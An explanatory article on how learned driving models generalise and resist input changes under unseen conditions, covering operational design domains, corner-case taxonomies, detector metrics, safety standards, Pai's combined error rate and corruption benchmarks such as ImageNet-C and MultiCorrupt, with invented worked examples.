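# Generalisation and robustness of learned driving models under unseen conditions

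## What counts as an unseen driving condition?

A learned driving model is a program that does some or all of the driving of a road vehicle, based on recorded examples instead of hand-written rules. Its builders collect recordings from cameras and other sensors, label each with the right answer, and adjust the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The recordings are finite, so the model will meet situations in traffic that they do not contain. Research on how models cope with such situations covers two different properties, generalisation and robustness, which need different tests. Both depend on what counts as "unseen", which is ambiguous. A scene can be new to one part of the software but routine for another, and the data can lack a condition that the manufacturer has promised to handle.

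### From camera frame to brakes

A camera behind the windscreen captures a frame of a city street with a pedestrian at the kerb. In the traditional modular design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe stage by stage in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, separate programs process the frame in sequence. Localisation software determines the car's position by comparing sensor readings with a stored map. A perception module typically draws a box around each object it detects, with a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score, and estimates the object's position and speed. A prediction module forecasts where the pedestrian will be over the next several seconds. A planner uses that forecast to compute a safe and comfortable path, here one that slows the car early, and a controller turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. The sequence repeats for each new frame.

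Errors pass down this chain. If the perception module misses a pedestrian, the prediction module can't forecast her movement, and the planner may steer the car into her. *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues, 2020) describes how perception errors can lead to potentially fatal decisions.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one learned mapping from sensor data to a path, or directly to steering and acceleration. Shafiee and colleagues describe an early example, PilotNet, which could follow a lane by mapping camera images to steering angles. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) uses conditional imitation learning as its example of a direct mapping. This method also takes in the car's own measurements and a high-level command, such as "turn left". According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version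 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single end-to-end network in 2024.

End-to-end designs are attractive because they address problems with how the modules in a modular design fit together. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that engineers may tune a perception module to score well on detection while the planner needs something else, and that each hand-over between modules can discard information from the original images. The term "end-to-end" is broad, and many current systems of this type still detect objects, track them and predict their motion internally. Under Guan and colleagues' definition, these systems are end-to-end because training optimises all of these stages for the final plan.

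What counts as unseen depends on the model's design. A perception module learns from images paired with boxes, so a condition is new to it when things look different from those images. An end-to-end model often learns from scenes paired with what a human driver did there. A street can be new to such a model even if every object in it is familiar, because no driver in the recordings had to respond in the way the situation requires. The recordings may include a few such situations, but Nebot and Berrio Perez note that human responses to unusual situations may be inconsistent, which would give the model contradictory examples.

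### Training data and its distribution

Most perception modules learn by supervised training. People label images, for instance by drawing a box round every pedestrian, and the model tries to predict those labels. A formula measures the disagreement as a single number, the loss, and an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, often millions of them, to reduce it. After many passes over the data, the predictions fit the labels well. This fit alone proves little, because a large enough model can memorise its examples.

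The team splits the labelled data before training. It uses the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between versions of the model. It uses the test set only at the end, to estimate how well the model performs on images that influenced neither step. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a team that shuffles single frames into the three sets will test its model on near-copies of its training images. Assigning each whole drive to one set avoids this.

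The split relies on the idea of a distribution, which is in principle a list of every scene that could occur and how often it does. Drawing data from a distribution means picking scenes at random with those frequencies, so rare scenes seldom or never appear. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) distinguishes two distributions. The target distribution covers every situation a car might encounter. A sensor *S* turns a real situation *x* into a recording *S*(*x*), and the recordings that a team has collected and labelled make up the observed distribution. Training, validation and test sets all come from the observed distribution. A good test score is therefore evidence of how a model handles scenes like those the team collected, but at best weak evidence of how it handles others.

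Training data can miss a condition because a fleet records only the cities and seasons it drives in. Shafiee and colleagues observe that a car trained on data from one country will face inputs in another that the data never included. Some conditions are also rare. Shafiee and colleagues put thick fog at 0.01% of typical driving in North America, so a random sample of a million frames would contain about a hundred foggy ones, and a test set made from a tenth of that sample would contain about ten.

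### Scoring a detector

A small invented example gives the usual measures. Suppose the test images contain four pedestrians, A to D, and the detector draws five boxes that it classes as pedestrians. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the hand-drawn one sufficiently; a common rule is that the shared area must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Sorted by confidence, the boxes look like this:

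| Confidence | What is in the box | Pedestrians found so far | Share of boxes correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian A | 1 of 4 | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | pedestrian B | 2 of 4 | 2/2 |
| 0.70 | a tree | 2 of 4 | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | pedestrian C | 3 of 4 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | a road sign | 3 of 4 | 3/5 |

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, here three of four, or 75%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, here 25%, and the two always add up to 100%. Pedestrian D is the false negative; the boxes on the tree and the road sign are false positives. Precision, the last column, is the share of boxes that are correct.

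Average precision combines recall and precision. It is the average, over all the real pedestrians, of the precision at each row where a new pedestrian turns up, with zero for every pedestrian the detector never found. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks differ in the details of this step. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean over object classes. If the same detector reaches 0.91 on cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.80.

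mAP can overstate how safe a detector is. A car that braked for every low-confidence detection would be undrivable, so engineers usually set a confidence threshold below which the planner ignores a box. With a threshold of 0.65, the detector in the table would miss pedestrian C and its recall would drop to 50%, but its mAP would stay the same. Averaging over conditions hides even more. If a test set has 9,900 pedestrians in clear weather and 100 in thick fog, a detector that finds 98% of the first group and 40% of the second has an overall recall of 97.4%, even though it misses most of the pedestrians in fog.

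### The operational design domain

Manufacturers build most automated driving systems for only some roads and some weather. These conditions are called the operational design domain, or ODD. The legal definition in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, covers limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), reworded several neighbouring definitions but left this one unchanged.

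An ODD can be narrow. A standard vocabulary entry, *operational design domain*, gives the example of a feature that works only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no construction. At the other extreme, the ISO specification *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* sets no limits for Level 5, the top of the Society of Automotive Engineers' automation scale. The concept matters most at Level 3, where a human must be ready to take over, and at Level 4, where nobody needs to watch the road as long as the car stays within its domain.

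The British Standards Institution's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) provides three headings for describing an ODD: scenery, meaning anything that does not move, such as roads and traffic lights; environmental conditions, mainly weather; and dynamic elements, mainly traffic. The entries can depend on one another. One example in the taxonomy is a system with a maximum speed of 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in rain.

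### Five kinds of unseen condition

With the data and the ODD in view, the ways in which a condition can be unseen fall into five kinds.

1. A new sample of familiar conditions. The car drives down a dry city street of a sort that its training data contain in abundance, with cars and pedestrians in an arrangement that no recording happens to show.
2. A degraded view of a familiar scene. The car turns west at sunset and the low sun blinds the camera.
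3. A new place or climate. A car whose training images all come from cities takes a trip into the countryside.
4. A new kind of object. A bear stands in the middle of a residential street.
5. A familiar object in a situation that calls for new behaviour. Traffic cones stand on an open road to mark an oil spill that is no longer visible, and the car has to steer around what looks like clean tarmac.

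All the examples except the ordinary street come from *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021), whose scheme is the closest published one to this list. It ranks unexpected situations by how hard they are to detect in theory. From easiest to hardest, they are bad pixels, changes of domain (place, weather, time of day), strange objects, odd scenes, and scenarios that unfold over a series of images. The scheme omits ordinary new samples because it catalogues departures from the normal, but they belong here because standard test sets measure performance on them.

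These categories overlap. Breitenstein and colleagues classify weather under domain, but fog on a familiar street mostly affects the image as a dirty lens does, so it makes sense to treat it as a degraded view. A winter that lines every road with snow piles is better treated as a new climate. Their example of a European car emerging from the Channel Tunnel into left-hand traffic is harder to classify. They count it as a change of domain, and the streets do look different, but the correct action also changes. A detector could perform perfectly there while the planner drove on the wrong side.

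Schmidt and colleagues object more fundamentally that lists of examples reflect what humans find difficult and ignore what a given dataset contains. For example, an earlier scheme counts traffic jams as anomalies, although the Level 3 systems then sold by BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams. Schmidt and colleagues instead propose a definition based on data, in which a recording *x* with correct label *y* is a corner case if its probability under the observed distribution is close to zero, *P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0. They distinguish corner cases in which the whole image is unusual but its contents are familiar, such as degraded views and new climates, from those in which an unfamiliar object appears in an otherwise ordinary image.

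Taken literally, the formula would cover every new photograph, because no finite collection contains exactly that image. It therefore needs some measure of similarity. One method Schmidt and colleagues use measures how far a new image lies from its nearest training images in the network's internal representation. They also hold that a condition stops being a corner case once the training data include it. This is reasonable for weather, with thousands of images, but it seems too quick for a single photograph of a bear at noon, which is unlikely to help the network much with a bear at night.

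Their main point still holds despite these doubts. Whether a condition is unseen depends on the particular dataset, so the same bear can be new to one company's model and familiar to another's. The formula is less useful for the cones and the oil. Schmidt and colleagues concede that some cases depend on context missing from the current image, such as the need to drive slowly past parked cars because a child may appear. They leave these cases to future work.

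### Inside the ODD and absent from the data

The manufacturer defines the ODD by deciding where the system may drive, but the training data may not cover the same conditions. It is harmless if a fleet has recorded plenty of snow for a car that its maker does not allow out in snow. The mismatch is dangerous when the ODD includes conditions missing from the recordings, which can easily happen under BSI's drafting rule. Anyone who defines an ODD in broad terms must comply with all the finer categories underneath, including those the definition never mentions. A company that writes "motorways" has therefore accepted motorways with and without active traffic management, even if its recordings show only motorways without it.

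Rare events widen the mismatch because an ODD can include "residential streets" in one line, but it is impossible to record everything that can happen on them. In the University of York's *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning* (2018), Simon Burton, then a safety expert at Bosch, lists among the causes of perception failure a lack of training data for critical situations and subtle differences between the training environment and the one in use. In European law, the Commission's category of "critical scenarios" covers exceptionally unlikely conditions and shortcomings of the system, with heavy rain and low sun glaring into the cameras as examples. Safety engineers call such a circumstance a triggering condition when it exposes a weakness that can lead to hazardous behaviour.

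A system can monitor its ODD during the drive and still miss an unseen condition. BSI requires a system to monitor the conditions of its ODD, and if they are significantly breached, the system may slow down, ask the driver to take over or bring the car to a safe stop. This monitoring covers things like rainfall and road type, which could all be within the ODD on the road with the cones and the vanished oil.

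## How do generalisation and robustness differ?

Generalisation is how well a model performs on average across the inputs it meets in use, so a model can generalise well and still fail on some of them. Robustness is whether the model's right answers stay right when an input changes slightly. In its strictest form, it allows no failures within the range of changes it covers. A model can therefore score well on either and badly on the other. Published definitions often blur the difference, and Pai (2025) argues in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that safety engineers should count both kinds of failure in a single error rate.

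### An average over everything the car meets

Take a detector *f* that receives an image *x*, for which the right answer is *y*. The simplest loss is the zero-one loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The generalisation error is the expected loss over the distribution of use:

*R*(*f*) = E[loss(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

The E stands for an average in which each image is weighted by how often it occurs on the road. With the zero-one loss, this average is the total probability of all the images the detector gets wrong. Pai proves that for a yes-or-no classifier it equals the model's probability of failure, a kind of measure safety engineers already use for hardware. Like overall recall, it barely changes when the detector fails in rare conditions such as thick fog.

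Teams don't know the distribution of use, so they can only estimate *R*(*f*) from the error on a test set. This error usually measures only generalisation within the training distribution. To measure generalisation to a shifted distribution, such as the same roads in winter, teams need images from that distribution.

People also confuse the generalisation error with the generalisation gap, which is the error in use minus the error on the training data. A detector that finds 99% of the pedestrians in its training images and 95% in new ones has a gap of four percentage points. A detector that finds 80% in both has no gap but misses one pedestrian in five. A small gap means a detector performs about as well on new images as on its training images, whether that performance is good or bad.

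### A guarantee around one image

Local robustness starts from a single image *x*. The tester chooses a way to measure the distance *d* between two images and a limit *ε* (epsilon) on that distance. The detector is robust at *x* if

*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *ε*

The distance might be measured as the largest change to any single brightness value in the image. With a limit of 2 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a person would see no difference, so the right answer stays the same. A full high-definition colour frame contains about 6.2 million brightness values, and each can take up to five settings within that limit. The number of permitted variants has more than four million digits, so no test can try them all, but a single failure among them breaks the guarantee.

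Engineers can assess robustness by searching for a failure or by trying to prove mathematically that none exists. They can also test a stated set of changes, such as several strengths of sensor noise, instead of every possible change, and count how many the model handles correctly. This last method produces another average rather than a worst case, though the average is taken over changes to known images.

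The robustness formula contains no probabilities, so an adversarial variant that would never arise by chance counts as much as ordinary sensor noise. The formula also doesn't refer to the training data, so a model can lack robustness at an image it was trained on. Generalisation, by contrast, always depends on what the training set contained.

The two quantities can be combined by finding the worst loss within distance *ε* of each image in the distribution of use and averaging those losses. The result, often called the robust error, equals the ordinary error plus the probability that the model gets an image right but fails on at least one other image within *ε* of it. It can never be lower than the ordinary error, because the images within *ε* include the unchanged one.

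All of this assumes that the tester knows the right answer. Many tests need no labels because they check only for stability, meaning that the output stays the same, *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*). A stable model can still be wrong. For example, a program that reported an empty road for every image would be perfectly stable. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on assessing neural networks has separate criteria for stability, sensitivity and relevance, so passing a stability check completes only part of a robustness assessment.

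### Two detectors and some deer

An invented example shows how generalisation and robustness scores can differ. Two pedestrian detectors process the same 1,000 frames, each with one pedestrian. The frames are new to both detectors but come from the same distribution as their training data. The tester then adds a small amount of noise to every frame and runs both detectors again. For simplicity, a detector that misses a pedestrian in a clean frame also misses them in the noisy version.

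| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Found in clean frames | 950 | 800 |
| Recall, clean | 95% | 80% |
| Lost when noise is added | 300 | 8 |
| Found in noisy frames | 650 | 792 |
| Recall, noisy | 65% | 79.2% |
| Share of clean detections that survive | 68.4% | 99% |

Detector A generalises better to clean frames, and detector B is far more robust to this noise. A's result could happen if most of its confidence scores were just above the threshold. It would then find nearly everyone in the clean frames, but a slight disturbance would push a third of those scores below the threshold. B finds fewer people, but its scores for them are well above the threshold.

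Both of the table's robustness figures are legitimate. The share of detections that survive isolates the effect of the noise, and B scores 99% on it, but it leaves out the 200 pedestrians B never found. Noisy recall includes them, so B scores only 79.2% on that measure. A paper that reports only the share of surviving detections could make a poor detector look safe.

Which detector has the higher average recall depends on how often noise occurs. If a share *p* of all frames is noisy, average recall is 95 − 30*p* per cent for A and 80 − 0.8*p* per cent for B. A therefore has the higher average unless more than about 51 per cent of frames are noisy. On a noisy stretch of road, however, B finds 14 more pedestrians in every hundred, even when A has the higher average overall.

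The 65% is an upper limit on A's local robustness in the strict sense, which is the share of frames at which A is robust to every noise pattern of that strength. The tester tried only one pattern per frame. Another pattern of the same strength might make A miss some of the 650 pedestrians it still detected, and a deliberate search would probably find patterns that make it miss more.

Detector C was trained on city images without any deer and treats every deer as background. In 100 frames with a deer in the road, it finds none, with or without added noise, so its recall is zero. Its stability is 100%, because its output is the same for the clean and noisy versions of each frame. Under the definition that requires a correct output, C fails on all 100 frames even without noise.

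C's failure is one of generalisation to a shifted distribution, and a standard test could miss it. Pedestrian recall doesn't measure whether a model detects deer, and a test set from the same cities contains none. Even a representative sample of driving might have a deer in only one frame out of 10,000, so missing every deer would raise the overall error by at most 0.01 percentage points. To detect the failure, somebody has to collect frames with deer and score them separately.

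### What the standards mean by robustness

Safety standards mostly list generalisation and robustness as separate properties, but define robustness broadly enough to cover both. The main standard for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) reports that it lists "AI robustness" and "generalization capability" separately, alongside other properties such as predictability and bias. ISO's August 2024 draft also separated the two, covering out-of-distribution data and distributional shift under data distributions, and "robust learning" under training measures.

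The formal definitions separate the two terms less clearly. ISO's published edition of December 2024 adopts the AI terms of ISO/IEC 22989, a general AI vocabulary, except where they conflict with safety-specific definitions. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) quotes that vocabulary's definition of robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its intended level of performance "under any circumstances", which would include meeting a deer or driving in a foreign country. If this definition applies to road vehicles without amendment, robustness includes generalisation to shifted distributions, and the two entries in the list overlap.

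*Landscape of AI safety concerns* narrows the definition by requiring a team to state which circumstances call for robustness and how much is sufficient. This makes the claim testable, but the term still covers any circumstances the team lists. A draft quality standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, is equally broad. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), the standard uses almost the same definition and includes generalisation under robustness in harsh environments. The survey adds that for neural networks the relevant circumstances are mainly changes in the input data, "such as domain change".

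ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, makes finer distinctions. Pavlitska and colleagues identify six properties in it for automotive camera perception, including generalisation, domain shift, and a combined entry for robustness and safeness. Listing domain shift separately is useful because it prevents a good score on familiar data from being treated as a score on new conditions. Pavlitska and colleagues' own definitions are looser, placing adversarial conditions under lack of generalisation and adversarial attacks under lack of robustness, so a deliberately altered road sign could fall under either.

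Other safety engineers classify failures by whether the developers anticipated the conditions. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), a study of a battery-charge estimator, uses "performance robustness" for safe operation under expected variations within the operating conditions, and "performance insufficiency" for failures that a system's technical limitations cause in unanticipated scenarios. Under this scheme, the same detector failing on the same snowy images could be classified differently depending on whether its developers had anticipated snow.

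*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the definition closest to the mathematics, describing robustness as a model's ability to withstand small changes in its input. These include natural changes such as lighting, equipment effects such as sensor noise, and adversarial examples. Robustness is one of several guarantees that a safety team may demand of a model, along with accuracy and well-calibrated confidence scores.

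Burton also shows how a strict guarantee becomes an average. Ideally, the output would satisfy the guarantees for every input that meets the assumptions about the car's surroundings, but nobody can prove this for real traffic. In practice, the guarantees must hold for a high enough share of inputs within the ODD, with each input weighted by its probability. If one of the guarantees is robustness, the requirement concerns the share of driving in which the model is robust, which is close to the robust error above. Burton adds that nobody can know the true probabilities for a system as complex as a self-driving car, so any failure rate measured this way is an approximation.

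### Pai's case for a single error rate

Pai, who works on aircraft software at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks 12 successive camera images for the sign, and the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. From this limit, Pai calculates that the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of single images, assuming the 12 images are independent.

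This calculation answers a question that Pai thinks the 2024 machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leaves open. In his reading, EASA proposes to connect an aircraft's safety objectives with a model's performance figures but does not make clear how to derive one from the other. His 12.4% is a generalisation error, which raises the question of where to count failures under noise or other disturbances.

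Pai's answer is that they belong in the same number. He notes that research on machine learning treats robustness separately, and he objects that fragile behaviour under disturbed or abnormal inputs results from an inadequate description of the ODD and of how often each input occurs in it. Aviation already takes this view of conventional software, where a lack of robustness counts as a fault in the requirements. If a program fails when a sensor sends an impossible value, somebody should have specified what to do with impossible values. By analogy, blurred and noisy images should be part of the model's specified input space, with their probabilities, and a failure on them is then an ordinary error. He proposes to split the total:

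*R*(*f*) = *R*<sub>r</sub>(*f*) + *R*<sub>g</sub>(*f*)

Here *R*<sub>r</sub> is the part of the error due to poor robustness and *R*<sub>g</sub> is the remainder. Pai suggests that *R*<sub>r</sub> might depend on how often abnormal inputs occur and cause failures, and leaves the details to future work.

A model that answered correctly on every possible input, including disturbed ones, would have both perfect generalisation and perfect robustness. The two properties differ only because real models fail on some inputs. Generalisation then depends on how often a model fails, and robustness on how close the nearest failure is to a given input.

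Suppose 2% of frames are noisy. Detector A's error is 0.05 from pedestrians it misses regardless of noise, plus 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 from those it loses to noise, for a total of 0.056. Detector B's error is 0.20 from the first source and 0.00016 from the second. With an error ceiling of 0.124, A passes and B fails. Separating the two sources of error shows that making B more resistant to noise would barely reduce its total. A single ceiling on total error also stops a team from passing two separate tests when the combined error exceeds what the system can tolerate.

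But the split hides how badly A does when noise is present, because a 30-point drop in recall adds only 0.6 points to the error. This matters more when noise lasts for more than a few frames, as it often does when the cause is a dark street or a faulty sensor. If noisy frames were scattered among clean ones, with the error of 0.056 spread evenly over all frames, the six-out-of-twelve rule would miss a pedestrian about once in a million approaches. But if 2% of approaches are noisy from start to finish, A misses 35% of frames on those approaches and the rule fails about 8.5% of the time. Over all approaches, that is about one failure in 590, more than eight times Pai's limit, even though A's average error is less than half the permitted maximum.

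B would do even worse overall, with about one failure in 256, but its average error of 0.20 is visibly high, while A's 0.056 looks safe. Pai knows that successive images resemble one another, and he insists that engineers verify the finished system on realistic sequences without assuming independence. A would still pass the earlier check, because that check uses his single error rate.

Deliberate attacks fit the sum poorly because their frequency depends on how often people choose to carry them out, whereas engineers can estimate the frequency of random noise, at least roughly. Pavlitska and colleagues give the example of a sticker on a vehicle that makes a network see an empty road. Before anyone designs the sticker, its frequency is zero and it contributes nothing to *R*<sub>r</sub>. Once the design is public, the frequency could rise suddenly without any change to the model. Pai's worked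 example avoids this problem by assuming that nothing in the processing adds adversarial changes to the images.

Splitting the total also requires a rule for assigning each failure to one part. In the two-detector example the rule is obvious, because every noisy frame has a clean version. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the clean frame but misses her in the noisy one, the noise caused the failure. A recording from a rainy night has no clean version, so if the detector misses a pedestrian, no measurement on that frame alone can show how much the rain, the darkness or an unfamiliar coat contributed. In practice, *R*<sub>r</sub> might cover only disturbances that a laboratory can add and remove.

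The claim about causes is doubtful too. A conventional program does what a programmer wrote, so a better requirement leads fairly directly to better code. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of machine-learning verification in the car industry, uses the traditional definition of robustness as correct function despite "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". A programmer can write a check for an invalid input, but a neural network has no line of code that handles noise. Adding noisy images to the specification shows the team what data to collect, but the trained network may remain fragile. Pavlitska and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that adversarial vulnerability comes from how networks divide up a high-dimensional space rather than from poor training. If so, a more complete account of the ODD would expose the weakness without removing it. *Landscape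 of AI safety concerns* treats an inadequately specified ODD as a separate safety concern, which seems better because either fault can occur without the other.

Pai's argument is strongest as advice on writing requirements. Abnormal inputs belong in the description of the ODD, and a team that leaves them out shouldn't be surprised when the model fails on them. For measurement, a team can safely use the total only alongside separate figures for each abnormal condition, which it needs anyway to calculate the total.

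### Where fog belongs

Fog is hard to classify because it comes in every density. The standard model of haze treats each pixel as a mixture of the object's own brightness and the brightness of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as roughly the distance over which fog cuts a beam of light to 5% of its strength. For an object at distance *D* and a visibility *V*, the object's share of the mixture is therefore

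*t* = 0.05^(*D*/*V*)

For a pedestrian 50 metres away, this gives:

| Visibility | Share of the pedestrian's contrast that remains |
|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86% |
| 100 m | 22% |
| 50 m | 5% |

At a visibility of 1,000 metres, a human driver would hardly notice the haze on a pedestrian so close, but the foggy image is far from the clear one in pixel distance. Fog with a brightness of 200 raises the brightness of a dark coat from 40 to about 62. This shift of 22 levels far exceeds the limit of 2 in the earlier example. A detector whose guarantee covers only changes within that limit therefore has no guarantee for even the lightest fog. Anyone who wants robustness to fog has to define the permitted changes by fog density instead of pixel values.

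At 100 metres, less than a quarter of the contrast is left, and distant cars and buildings have vanished. The picture looks more like other foggy pictures than like the clear original. By Schmidt and colleagues' data-based definition, this fog is a familiar condition for a fleet that has recorded many foggy mornings and a new one for a fleet from a dry climate.

At 50 metres, the camera records very little evidence of the pedestrian, but the right answer hasn't changed because she is still there. If the fog were slightly denser or the sensor slightly noisier, no model could find her, however robust it was or however much fog its training data contained. Instead of a better model, the system would then need another type of sensor, a lower speed or an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes such fog.

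Tests of robustness and generalisation can be told apart by whether they use paired images. This is more practical than looking for a fog density that separates similar inputs from new conditions, because there is no natural border. If the tester adds simulated fog to clear frames and compares the model's outputs on the two versions of each frame, the test measures robustness to a corruption. The scene and the right answer are the same in both versions, so any lost detection is due to the simulated fog. If the tester instead makes and labels new recordings in real fog, the test measures generalisation, either within the training distribution or to a shifted one.

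The two tests can give different results because real fog changes the scene as well as the image. Drivers switch on their lights and slow down, fog scatters the headlight beams, wet roads reflect light, and fewer people may be out walking. A detector might cope with simulated fog at every density and still fail on a foggy road because the simulation left out the glare from oncoming headlights. It might also do better on a real road than in simulation if the artificial fog looks wrong in ways that confuse it.

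Papers often report both kinds of result as robustness to weather. If the clear and foggy frames come from different streets, a drop in recall from 90% to 70% combines the effects of the fog and the streets. The detector might have done just as badly on the second set of streets in sunshine.

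## How is robustness to similar inputs measured?

Most robustness tests compare a model's outputs on labelled frames with its outputs on altered copies of those frames. The same hand-drawn boxes can be reused for copies with noise, blur, snow or anything else a program can simulate, so the copies need no new labelling.

### A corruption benchmark, step by step

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the procedure that most corruption benchmarks follow. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, tests classifiers, which name the main object in a photograph.

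1. Take labelled images that the model did not train on. ImageNet-C uses the validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs.
2. Measure the model's error on the clean images.
3. Apply every corruption at every severity. ImageNet-C has 15 corruptions, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each, so every photograph gets 75 damaged copies.
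4. Run the unchanged model on all the copies and record the error for each combination.
5. Combine the 75 error rates into one score.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions used in the test, because the test should measure how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the last step compares each result with a baseline. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If *E*<sub>s,c</sub> is the error under corruption *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

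CE<sub>c</sub> = (sum of *E*<sub>s,c</sub> over the severities) / (the same sum for the baseline)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE<sub>c</sub> over all corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. A relative version first subtracts each model's clean error from its error at every severity, so it compares only the increase in error that the corruptions cause.

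Tests of object detectors more often report the share of clean performance retained. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, average the detector's score *P* over all corruptions and severities and divide by the clean score:

share retained = (mean of *P*<sub>c,s</sub>) / *P*<sub>clean</sub>

A small invented benchmark with two corruptions and three severities shows how the measures behave:

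| | Clean error | Errors under noise | Errors under fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 15%, 25%, 50% | 12%, 18%, 30% |
| Baseline | 20% | 30%, 50%, 70% | 22%, 25%, 33% |

The model's corruption error is 90/150 = 60% for noise and 60/80 = 75% for fog, so its mCE is 67.5%. Its average accuracy is 75% under corruption and 90% on clean images, so it retains 83% of its clean performance, compared with 77% for the baseline. The model looks more robust on both measures, but its relative corruption error averages 108%. This error is 67% for noise and 150% for fog, because fog added 30 points to the model's errors and 20 to the baseline's.

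Real classifiers show a similar conflict. From AlexNet to the newer, much deeper ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich nevertheless found almost no change in relative robustness, which means that ResNet-50 did better on damaged photographs mainly because it was more accurate overall.

### Benchmarks for driving

Michaelis and colleagues applied the same 15 corruptions to Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The average precision of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell by about two-thirds, from 36.4 to 12.2. Mask R-CNN, a related detector, scored slightly higher on clean images (37.5) but slightly lower on corrupted ones (11.7).

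They also tested four versions of Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, each with a different network for the first stage of image processing. Scores on clean images ranged from 36.3 to 41.3, and every version lost about 18 points on corrupted ones. The share of the score retained rose from 50.2% to 56.6% only because the same loss is a smaller part of a higher score. A reader therefore needs the clean score, the corrupted score and the ratio.

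Cars also need to locate objects in three dimensions, and many use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), the benchmarks KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C apply 27 types of degradation to three public driving datasets. nuScenes-C scores detectors over ten object classes by mAP and by the nuScenes detection score, which also penalises errors in a box's position, size and motion (*Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2024). *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) reports results on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

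RoboBEV applies eight corruptions to models that combine several cameras. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies ten corruptions, at three severities, to camera and lidar data together. These include weather and sensors that are out of sync or slightly misaligned with each other. It tests five detectors that use both sensors, and the table gives the share of the clean nuScenes detection score that each retained.

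| Detector | Fewer laser beams | Fog | Missing camera frames | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 78.6% | 80.6% | 97.4% | 86.5% |
| SparseFusion | 68.9% | 76.7% | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| BEVfusion | 67.6% | 75.2% | 97.4% | 83.0% |
| TransFusion | 63.3% | 75.4% | 98.5% | 82.4% |
| DeepInteraction | 65.5% | 58.3% | 84.2% | 79.5% |

The means differ by only seven points, but the fog scores differ by 22. TransFusion loses little of its score when camera frames go missing, but more than a third when the lidar has fewer beams. Beemelmanns and colleagues explain that it detects candidate objects from the lidar data alone. Its high camera scores may therefore mean only that it makes little use of the cameras. The missing-camera test is also mild in one respect, because it drops frames at random moments, whereas a broken camera usually stays broken.

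### Fog, severity levels and lost pedestrians

ImageNet-C simulates fog by laying randomly generated cloud patterns over a photograph. These patterns cover near and distant objects equally, whereas real fog obscures distant objects more.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked how much such differences matter. They took models that label every pixel of a street scene and measured the correlation between the models' scores on simulated corruptions and their scores on images recorded in real bad weather. A correlation of 1 would mean the simulated scores perfectly predict which models do better in reality.

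| Simulated corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable way to compare models overall. That seems fair for the mean, but there is little support for a claim about fog, since simulated frost was a better guide to real fog than simulated fog was. Even the high figure for snow concerns only how models compare with one another, so a model could rank first in both real and simulated snow and still miss far more pedestrians in the real snow.

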